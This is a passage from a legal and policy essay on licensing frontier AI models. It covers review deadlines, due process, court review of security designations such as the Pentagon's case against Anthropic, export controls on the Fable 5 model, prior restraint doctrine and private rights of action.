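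An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that holding a model back costs $50 million a week, counting the losses of both developer and users. Four weeks cost $200 million. If the model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, the expected harm is

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million.

Even if the four weeks removed the whole risk, the delay would cost 20 times as much as it saved. Now suppose that the chance is 5% and the harm would be $100 billion:

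0.05 × $100 billion = $5 billion.

The expected harm is now 25 times the loss caused by the delay, so removing only 4% of the risk would offset that loss.

Unfortunately, officials facing a deadline with an unfinished test don't know which of these models they have. Suppose that a share *q* of such models are of the dangerous kind and that another four weeks would remove the risk completely. Holding all of them back is worthwhile if

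5,000*q* + 10(1 − *q*) > 200,

with the figures in millions of dollars. This comes out at *q* above about 3.8%, or roughly one model in 26. If the extra weeks remove only half the risk, the figure rises to about 7.8%, or one in 13.

Neither default is right for every model, and a quick early screen could be more useful than arguing over the final deadline. If testers can identify the obviously harmless models in three days, a stricter default for the rest will delay far fewer harmless models. Testing may also be unfinished because early results looked strange and the testers kept investigating, in which case the models still being tested are more dangerous than average. Officials should therefore treat a delay differently depending on whether they have found something or have not started.

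These calculations are only as good as their probabilities, and nobody can currently measure a probability such as a 5% chance of a $100 billion attack. An official can reach almost any answer by adjusting that figure. But anyone who wants a default has to make such a guess, and it is better to write it down so that others can criticize it.

### Models that nobody can recall

The comparison changes if a developer releases a model's weights. If a default release of a hosted model proves to be a mistake, the developer can switch the model off within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, although a criminal keeps any attack code the model has already written. Nobody can recall published weights, and Khan notes that the developer cannot even observe incidents once the weights are out.

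Suppose a dangerous model does $100 million of damage a week. If the developer hosts it and shuts it down after three weeks, the loss is $300 million. If the weights are public and defenders need a year to adapt, the loss is $5.2 billion. A regulator that misses its deadline may therefore be justified in letting a hosted model be released by default, but in holding back open weights of the same capability until it makes a positive finding. The FDA treats drugs in much the same way. A company can begin a small trial if the agency doesn't respond, but it needs the agency's approval to sell the drug.

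A government could combine the two by letting a developer offer a hosted version when the deadline passes and publish the weights only after officials have cleared them. Experience with the hosted version would also show testers how people actually misuse the model. But a university laboratory that publishes its weights may have no servers on which to offer a hosted version. And an official who disliked open models could block them without ever giving a reason, just by leaving the file in a drawer. Deemed refusal would be better than endless silence here, provided that the developer could then challenge the refusal. (Courts also limit how long a government may hold up speech before deciding, which may matter for published weights.)

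Even for open weights, the stricter default makes sense only if waiting prevents harm. If an equally capable Chinese model is already available for download, holding back an American one protects almost nobody. Officials should have to consider this before they refuse a license.

### Stopping the clock

Any deadline can lead to disputes about when it begins. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, under the old 60-day rule. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official reviewing the drug, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. By the time the company withdrew the application in 1962, doctors elsewhere had linked the drug to birth defects. Kelsey was plainly right to keep it off the market, but a lazy or hostile official could have used the same method to delay a harmless drug.

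Applicants also help officials extend deadlines. A company will often withdraw its notice of a foreign investment and file again if the president might otherwise block the deal. In 2023 companies withdrew roughly a quarter of their notices and refiled most of those. Nippon Steel did this in September 2024 during its bid for US Steel, which delayed the decision until after the presidential election. Chemical companies similarly agree to suspend the EPA's review period while they answer questions, because the agency may otherwise impose a restriction. An AI developer would probably agree to more time under the same pressure, and official statistics would record its review as on time.

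One partial remedy is to give officials a few days to reject an incomplete file, with a list of everything missing. If they didn't reject it in that time, the clock would start automatically, and later requests for more information could stop it only once, for a fixed time. This requires a published list of what belongs in the file, including the model itself, its safeguards and the computing access that testers need.

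AI models raise an extra difficulty because the developer may change the model during the review. Suppose testers find a jailbreak in the third week and the developer trains a new classifier to block it. If that fix restarts the review period, the developer has a reason to leave the flaw alone or argue that it doesn't matter. If no change restarts the period, a developer can submit a weak early version and substitute a stronger one on the twenty-ninth day. A sensible rule would restart the period when a change makes the model more capable, and add perhaps a week when the developer only strengthens the safeguards. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for retesting later versions, which would address part of this problem, but someone would still have to decide which changes count.

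Default release also gives officials a reason to refuse when they would rather say "not yet". Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a US state that doesn't rule on a project's effect on water quality within a year loses its right to object. California and Oregon repeatedly let the owner of dams on the Klamath River withdraw and resubmit the same request, which kept the matter open for more than a decade. A federal appeals court ended that arrangement in 2019. California also refused applications "without prejudice", meaning that the applicant could try again, and in 2022 the same court held that such a refusal counted as acting in time.

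An AI regulator could likewise refuse a model on the last day of a review to gain more time for testing. Congress could make this harder by requiring evidence of a specific danger for any refusal, so that an unfinished test would not be enough. That would protect developers from refusals used only to delay, but it would also release a dangerous model if testers ran out of time before finding the danger. Counting refusals and later approvals would help Congress detect the practice. If a regulator refused ten models a year and cleared eight of them a month later with no change in the models, it would be using refusals as extensions, and Congress would know that the deadline was too short or the regulator had too few testers.

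## Reasons, appeals and review by courts

An official who refuses to license a model on the last day of a review may have found a real danger, misread a test result or wanted more time. The developer cannot tell which unless the official gives reasons, and can do little about it unless someone with the power to change the decision will listen. In the usual American procedure, the official gives notice and reasons, the company replies, a superior reconsiders, and a court decides whether the decision was lawful. Several companies that the government regarded as security risks have tested this procedure, and in 2026 two courts disagreed about how much of it the Pentagon owed Anthropic.

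### What each step corrects

Notice gives a company time to prepare. Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice in June. With a few days, it might have moved banks and hospitals to an older model or built a way to check customers' nationality, and it could have asked a judge to intervene before it lost any business.

An official who gives reasons for a decision is committed to them, because courts normally judge an agency's decision only on the reasons it gave at the time. Government lawyers therefore cannot defend a bad decision with a better argument they thought of later. Having to write the reasons down may also make an official realize that he doesn't know why a model is dangerous.

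A chance to reply lets a company correct mistakes of fact, especially about things it understands better than the official does. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly because an under secretary feared that the company might disable or alter its Claude model in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's staff explained in sworn statements that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government produced no evidence that the company could (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon might have cleared this up by calling the company before applying the label.

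An internal appeal goes to a superior or a separate panel, who can act quickly, see secret evidence and change a decision that was lawful but unwise. However, they may not be independent of the official who made the decision. Under the export rules, a company can ask the under secretary who runs BIS to reconsider an action, but the restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. Secretary Lutnick signed the Fable letter, so an appeal would have required the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, to overrule his own boss.

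A judge is independent but mainly reviews whether the decision was lawful. If the reasons were inadequate, the judge often sends the matter back to the agency, and the official may reach the same result with better reasons.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The leading case on how much process this requires is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after reviewing his file, and he argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, and told judges to weigh three things:

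1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that an official who blocks a model immediately has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that asking the developer first would take two days and cut this to 5%. If a mistaken block costs $200 million, asking first saves 0.15 × $200 million = $30 million on average. If the model does an expected $5 million of harm each day it stays on sale, the two-day delay costs $10 million, so the official should ask first. If the expected harm is $100 million a day, the official should block the model immediately and hear the developer afterwards. Judges don't do these calculations, but they do allow officials to act first in an emergency.

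The Court accepted a later hearing for Eldridge partly because he would get his missed payments back if he won. A developer generally cannot recover revenue it loses because of a mistaken security order, so a later hearing protects it less.

The test also applies only if the developer has a liberty or property interest. People have a property interest in a licence only where the law limits an official's freedom to refuse it. Perversely, the more discretion Congress gives an official over AI licences, the less process the Constitution may require from him. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of proposals for approving models, considers due process a negligible obstacle to an approval system, but advises regulators to specify what entitlement a laboratory has and when it begins. A developer whose model is already on sale, as Fable 5 was, has a stronger claim than one asking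 permission for the first time.

### Deference in security cases

Government lawyers defending a security decision usually cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance, largely because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that a federal personnel board could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether Egan was a risk. It reasoned that predicting risk should be left to people with the necessary expertise, and said that judges are reluctant to intrude on security matters unless Congress tells them to. The analogy with AI models is loose, because nobody has a right to a clearance, whereas Americans can ordinarily sell software without asking permission.

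Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that it could still review the procedure. It ruled that Ralls should have had, at a minimum, notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The ruling didn't restore the wind farms, and Ralls settled the following year.

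Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, had more success challenging the evidence against it. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company, which would have stopped Americans from investing in it. Officials relied mainly on its work on 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder for building socialism. In March a judge suspended the listing because this was far too little evidence, and the Pentagon withdrew the listing in May.

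Companies that later challenged their place on a similar list at first met more deferential judges. In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that some of the evidence came from an article that the Pentagon added to the record three weeks after Hesai had asked for judgment. The Pentagon blamed an administrative error. Clough's *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reversed Friedman because the Pentagon had given Hesai no process before listing it, but left the listing in effect. Hesai says the Pentagon must now show it the unclassified evidence and hear its answer before deciding again, according to Global Times' *Hesai wins a legal challenge to DOD’s ‘Chinese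 military company’ designation* (2026).

The drone maker DJI won less that month. The Pentagon's report on the company had a section headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base", but officials had blacked out everything under that heading in the public version. Friedman had upheld the Pentagon's claim without reading the secret version. According to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for him to read it, but rejected DJI's due process claim. To win that claim, DJI had to show that the listing broadly shut it out of its business, which was hard for a firm with 90% of the world's consumer drone market. A leading AI laboratory making the same argument could lose for the same reason.

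Also in August, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the listing of WuXi AppTec, another Chinese company, after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). So judges sometimes reject security claims on the facts. A company that wins only on procedure may stay under the restriction for months while officials try again.

Courts defer more to Congress than to a single department. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The justices accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users, but they relied on the public record and did not use the classified evidence the government had offered. The case therefore gives only limited support to an official who restricts a model on undisclosed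 evidence.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the Pentagon wanted their contract to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement, before a trial judge in California. It challenged the other designation directly in the D.C. Circuit.

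The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that an official wrote after two of the three actions Lin was reviewing. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that officials did not trust a company that criticized them in the press, and Lin held that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the First Amendment.

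She also found a due process violation. Officials may skip prior notice in a real emergency, for example to stop a suspected terrorist group from moving its money. But a few days earlier Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, and his department kept negotiating with the company afterwards. Secrecy did not justify skipping notice either, since the government later filed the entire record in public.

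On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to worry that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. The statute covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted using training to build restrictions into a model as manipulation, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

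The majority rejected the due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it and let it contest the decision. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it received a notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court excused the lack of earlier process because of urgency, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

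The two readings of the statutes can be reconciled, because the statute in the California case requires an "adversary" and the other does not. The two views of urgency are harder to reconcile, because they concern the same officials in the same week. Lin's view seems more persuasive. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, so it could probably have waited two days for a reply. The majority's best argument is that a judge who guesses wrong about a weapons system in wartime may not be able to undo the result.

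Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and said that the Pentagon had announced the designation before doing the required analysis. "Conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext," they wrote, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects one here because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request is known as of early December. Until the court decides, Anthropic has an injunction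 against one designation and remains subject to the other.

These rulings concern what the government buys, and even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. A licensing order can stop a developer from selling a model to anyone. The private interest under *Mathews* would then be larger, although the danger to the public might be too.

### Whether judges know enough

At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said of the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their worry is reasonable. A judge trained in law cannot work out in a week whether a model could black out a city, and a mistaken order to release it could kill people. Officials have testers and intelligence reports, and voters can hold an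 administration responsible.

But a judge can review a licensing decision without evaluating the model. Lin did not need to understand neural networks to notice that the government had no evidence for its main technical claim. A judge reviewing a licensing decision could similarly check whether the official consulted the testers, answered the developer's main objection and treated rival models the same way. Federal courts can also appoint a neutral expert, and a judge could compare the decision with any findings published by an independent testing body. Judges are less able to predict whether attackers will soon get round a safeguard, so they should usually defer to the official on that question.

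Courts defer too much to a licensing authority when they accept uncertainty alone as justification for a restriction. No one fully understands how any frontier model works, so the authority could give that reason for restricting any of them, and a court that accepted it as sufficient would have nothing left to review.

### What remains of review in export cases

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts set aside a decision by most federal agencies if it is arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions on export controls from nearly all of the 1946 act, including its provisions for court review and the duty to invite public comment on new rules. Congress has long treated export controls this way because they often depend on intelligence and have to keep up with events abroad.

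A company can still bring constitutional claims, since courts assume that Congress allows them unless a statute clearly rules them out. It can also argue that officials acted *ultra vires*, or wholly outside their powers, but it must show more than an ordinary mistake about the statute. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese yarn maker challenged its blacklisting by the Commerce Department over forced labour, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it because any error was not blatant enough. In 2025 the Supreme Court likened such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

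Finally, a company can disobey the order and argue in the penalty hearing or criminal trial that it was invalid. Commerce had reportedly threatened Anthropic with prosecution, and few executives would risk that to test a legal theory.

A judge who thought that a chatbot's reply is not an export might therefore have had to leave the Fable directive in place, provided that Commerce's reading was not obviously absurd. Judges in export cases may never carry out the independent reading of statutes that *Loper Bright* requires. By contrast, judges applied the ordinary standards of review in the 2020 TikTok cases, which concerned emergency economic powers. Officials who choose the export statute therefore face weaker review. Congress could restore ordinary review for AI models without extending it to other exports, such as machine tools and missile parts.

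### Secret evidence

American judges can read classified evidence privately, without the company or its lawyers present. A judge who reads the redacted passages can see whether they contain any real evidence. Private review works less well when the file contains a plausible but false technical claim, because nobody present has a reason to challenge it. A court can ask for an unclassified summary or let lawyers with security clearances see the file. The D.C. Circuit left it to Judge Friedman to decide whether DJI's lawyers would have any access. If the government successfully claims that a fact is a state secret, the judge can't consider it, which sometimes ends the case.

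Britain uses special advocates, who are independent barristers with security clearance. Parliament created the role in 1997 for deportation cases and extended it to ordinary civil cases in 2013. A special advocate sees the secret evidence, argues for more of it to be disclosed to the person it is kept from, and cross-examines the government's witnesses on that person's behalf. But after seeing the material, she generally can't discuss the case with him without the court's permission. If the secret evidence is that he was in Leeds on a certain day, she can't ask him where he was. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people under control orders, which could confine them at home for much of the day, must be told enough of the case against them to instruct their lawyers effectively. Courts have not extended this right to everyone, and a company protecting its revenue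 would probably be told less. Most special advocates opposed the 2013 extension as unfair.

This barrier would often matter more in AI cases than in deportation cases. Suppose the secret file contains a transcript in which Fable helps to attack a water company. An engineer at Anthropic could say whether the attack would work, or whether an older model does the same, but the advocate can't ask her. A security-cleared outside expert would help, if the court could find one without ties to a competitor.

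Explaining how an intelligence agency learned of a jailbreak might get an informant killed, but the developer has to see the jailbreak itself to fix it. If officials cannot show it without exposing a source, a judge should at least read the file before the order is renewed by default.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

If releasing a model counts as speech, the First Amendment requires more than *Mathews* does. A rule that people must get official permission before they publish is a prior restraint, the kind of censorship that American courts distrust most. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and set three conditions for such systems:

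- the censor has the burden of proving that the film is unprotected;
- the censor must, within a short fixed period, either license the film or go to court to stop it;
- the court must decide promptly.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, used *Freedman* against export controls on encryption. He wanted to publish the source code of his program Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence. A trial judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The panel found that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no effective review. But the opinion is not a precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before a rehearing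 took place. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, and that ruling still stands.

First Amendment protection for source code extends less easily to AI models. Programmers read source code to learn from each other, but nobody reads a model's weights, which can number a trillion. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people write with its help, but not the weights. A hosted model also gives its users information, and they have a right to receive speech. Courts have barely begun to address this question. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a Florida judge declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

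Even if speech protection applied, a restriction could survive. In the TikTok case the Supreme Court assumed that the statute burdened speech and still upheld it, because lawmakers had a serious purpose unrelated to what anyone said on the app. An official could make the same argument for restricting a model because it can break into computers, but not for trying to change the political opinions it expresses. Mark and Scher think that a release licence would survive as an administrative restraint with procedural safeguards, which is plausible. But the American arrangements of 2026 had almost none of the safeguards in *Freedman*. In June neither Commerce nor the officials who dealt with OpenAI had to go to a judge or decide by a deadline.

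### An order that ends within three weeks

Commerce controlled Fable 5 for 18 days. Judging by the dates of other rulings, a court would probably find it hard to act that quickly.

| Restriction | Imposed | First ruling for or against suspending it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi listing | 14 January 2021 | 12 March 2021, suspended | 57 days |
| Anthropic, California case | 27 February 2026 | 26 March 2026, suspended | 27 days |
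| Anthropic, Washington case | 3 March 2026 | 8 April 2026, not suspended | 36 days |
| Fable 5 controls | 12 June 2026 | None before the controls ended on 30 June | 18 days |

Lin ruled only 17 days after Anthropic filed its California case on 9 March. At that pace, a suit over Fable filed on 13 June would have produced a ruling on 30 June, the day the controls ended. Anthropic might also have lost. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Washington designation, it weighed what the judges called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

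Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get faster and better results than a lawsuit. That is sensible advice for one company, but if every company follows it, no court will rule on what the export statute allows, and officials can extract promises without having to defend the order that prompted them.

Once an order ends, a judge will usually dismiss a challenge to it as moot. Courts make exceptions for conduct that officials could easily resume, and for restrictions that end too soon to be litigated and are likely to affect the same plaintiff again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man challenge his former place on the No Fly List because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back. Anthropic releases several models a year and could make a similar argument. Legion, a customer, has already sued. A ruling in 2027 would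 clarify the law for the next developer but would not recover the lost weeks.

Courts can work faster when the government has to start the case. On 15 June 1971 the US government asked a judge to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government on 30 June. Congress could borrow the requirement that the government go to court from *Freedman*, whether or not model release is speech. An emergency order might lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it. Fairly weak evidence should be enough at first, because the judge would sometimes have to decide before the testers had finished, but stronger evidence might be required after a month. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which keeps most challenges out of court until the final order, would probably have been too slow for Fable.

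### A request instead of an order

The delay of GPT-5.6 leaves even less to appeal, because officials only asked for it, and a request does not require anyone to act. Courts reviewing an agency normally require a final action with legal consequences. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that even a social media post by Hegseth qualified, because it told contractors to immediately stop dealing with Anthropic.

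Some requests, however, are threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it recommended prosecutions. A police officer usually called soon afterwards to ask what they had done in response. The commission had no power to ban a book, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was an unlawful system of informal censorship.

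The Court applied the same idea in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told insurers she would be more lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped working with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the case proceed. An official violates the First Amendment if her conduct "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" in order to suppress speech. Judges consider her tone, her power over the target, whether the target felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages.

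On these tests OpenAI would have an arguable but weak case. The recent Fable directive had made officials' power highly visible, but nobody has reported a threat or published the wording of the request. OpenAI's announcement of the preview didn't suggest duress, although a company under duress might say the same things. A message saying "remember what happened to Fable" would help OpenAI show coercion, but the company would still have to show that officials were suppressing speech, when their apparent concern was hacking.

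OpenAI is unlikely to sue anyway, because it still needs these officials' goodwill. The Cato Institute argues that such informality makes the current system worse than a formal licensing process, in which officials would have to publish reasons and hear appeals. That is a fair point about accountability, but an informal request is also easier to refuse than a licensing decision, at least for a company that expects no consequences for refusing.

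Congress could reduce the difference between a request and an order. A statute could require officials who ask a developer to delay a model to put the request in writing, name any legal power they might use if the developer refuses, and publish the request within a month. If the delay lasted longer than, say, ten days, the developer could treat the request as an order and challenge it in court. An official could still make the request by telephone, and a developer hoping for favourable treatment would not report it.

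## Private rights of action

A developer that challenges a licensing decision in court nearly always argues that officials were too strict. If officials were too lenient, the developer has no reason to sue, and the people its model might harm were never part of the licensing case. Legislators can let these people sue by creating a private right of action, which is a legal right for someone other than the government to enforce a legal duty in court.

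Suppose that a criminal uses a newly released model to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient who misses an operation might sue the developer for damages. An advocacy group might sue to make the developer carry out a public duty, such as running legally required tests that it skipped, even if the attack hurt nobody in the group. The group might also sue the agency that failed to test the model, to make it follow the law.

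### Mistakes that no developer appeals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only developers can appeal and that an office reviews 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. It gets one in five wrong in each group, so it blocks 18 harmless models and clears two dangerous ones. The developers of all 26 blocked models appeal, and the appeal board clears 15 of the harmless models and, by mistake, one of the dangerous ones. Only three harmless models are still blocked, but three dangerous models are now on sale instead of two. A better board would clear fewer dangerous models, but it could not take the first two off the market, because developers appeal only when their own models are blocked.

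Officials also learn which decisions get them into trouble. An official who expects a lawsuit after every refusal and none after an approval will be tempted to approve doubtful models, especially if the developer is rich or has friends in the White House. Officials can also be tempted to refuse too much. Drug regulators get the blame when a medicine they approved kills people, but rarely when patients die waiting for a good one, because the families seldom know whom to blame. If an AI licensing office became overcautious for the same reason, its more common mistake would be refusing models it should have approved, which developers' appeals would correct.

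The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill in April 2024 that would have required permits for the most capable AI systems. The blogger thezvi notes in *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading of the bill, that a company could appeal a refusal to a board and then to the courts. He thought this was backwards because companies got several tries, when the top priority should be never to release a dangerous model in error. Jules Robins, another reader of the bill, noticed that a second official in the agency would have had legal standing to argue that the agency's head was not being cautious enough. This provision is clever because such an official would already know the secret evidence, although Robins worried that confidentiality rules could get in the way.

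### What a plaintiff has to show

Congress often creates a duty without stating whether private people can enforce it. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's English-only driving test under a federal regulation against practices with discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court held that she could not sue to enforce the regulation, because Congress had not shown that it intended to let private people do so. If an AI statute doesn't mention private suits, judges will probably leave its enforcement to the government.

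Federal courts hear only real disputes, so even a plaintiff whom a statute expressly permits to sue needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group used it to challenge a rule about American-funded projects abroad. Two members had visited the habitats of crocodiles in Egypt and elephants in Sri Lanka, and hoped to go back some day. The Supreme Court found these plans too vague to establish an injury, and held that Congress cannot give everyone standing merely to see the law obeyed.

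The credit bureau TransUnion wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because TransUnion had sent the false information to businesses. The other 6,332 had errors only in TransUnion's own files, and the Court held that this did them no concrete harm, although Congress had given them a right to sue.

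Anyone who sues over the risk of a future AI disaster will have serious trouble establishing standing. Courts sometimes accept a risk as an injury if it can be quantified. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit heard a challenge to an EPA rule that allowed more use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council had nearly half a million members, and by one estimate the rule gave each of them an extra one-in-200,000 chance of skin cancer. The court could therefore expect at least two members to fall ill, and it let the group sue. Nobody can make a similar calculation for the risk that a model helps someone attack a power station. A rival developer could establish standing more easily, since it loses customers when officials clear a competitor too soon, but it would also have an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger.

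Courts are also reluctant to review inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs the agency had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court presumed that judges should not review such refusals, because an agency has to choose where to use its staff and money. Congress can overcome the presumption by specifying when the agency must act.

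In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. The statute in that case required the government to keep certain land suitable for protection as wilderness, and environmentalists complained that officials were letting off-road vehicles damage it. Under this rule, a duty to test every AI model above a published threshold within 30 days would be much easier to enforce than a duty to "protect the public from dangerous models," which would be almost unenforceable. If Congress wants outsiders to be able to enforce a licensing law, it therefore has to set exact criteria and deadlines, which also help developers.

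Commerce lifted the Fable 5 controls in June 2026, and anyone who sued on the ground that this was too early would have failed on nearly every point. The export statute exempts such decisions from ordinary review, and no law required Commerce to restrict the model in the first place. The plaintiff would also have had to show an injury of their own, when the only change was that the model was back on sale.

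Leniency would be easier to challenge under a licensing law than under a bare power to block models, because granting a licence is a decision, while leaving a model alone may not be. This advantage would disappear if models could be released by default, without a decision. In 2014 the four members of the federal energy commission split evenly over the results of a New England electricity auction, and the prices took effect automatically. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2016 that there was no decision to review. Congress made such outcomes reviewable for electricity rates in 2018. It could do the same for AI by treating every default release as an approval that outsiders can challenge.

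### Citizen suits under the Clean Air Act

Congress added a citizen suit provision to the Clean Air Act in 1970. Anyone with standing can sue a polluter for exceeding an emission limit, or sue the head of the EPA for failing to perform a duty that leaves no discretion. The plaintiff must normally give 60 days' notice, which gives the polluter time to fix the problem and the government time to bring its own case. If the government is already diligently pursuing the polluter in court, citizens can join that case but not start another. Penalties go to the Treasury rather than the plaintiff, though a judge can order the other side to pay legal fees.

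Studies suggest that these suits affect when the EPA acts more than what it does. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in 2014 that the EPA had issued 32 major rules in about five years, including nine Clean Air Act rules that followed settlements of lawsuits over missed deadlines. GAO judged the settlements' effect to be limited because they set dates for the rules but not their content. Critics suspect that agencies welcome some of these suits, because a settlement with a friendly group lets officials present their own priorities as a court's orders. GAO's finding addresses only part of that complaint, since an agency that rushes one rule has fewer people to work on the others.

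In a 2011 report on all environmental cases against the EPA, GAO found that companies and trade associations had brought 48%, and environmental and citizens' groups 30%. Large AI developers would probably use a right to sue the licensing agency at least as often as their critics would.

Suits against polluters can succeed where regulators have done little, but they can take many years. In 2010 two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil over thousands of unlawful emissions from its complex in Baytown, Texas, relying heavily on the company's own reports. A judge set a penalty of $14.25 million, which an appeals court left in place in December 2024. By then, most AI models from 2010 were obsolete. A citizen suit about AI releases would need a notice period of days rather than months, and plaintiffs would need access to records like Exxon's reports. There is little good evidence on whether citizen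 suits have made the air cleaner overall.

### Fingerprints and faces in Illinois

Illinois has tried private enforcement against technology companies on a large scale. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or scan faces. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation, or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that plaintiffs need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. Illinois can allow suits that Congress cannot because the federal limits on standing don't bind state courts.

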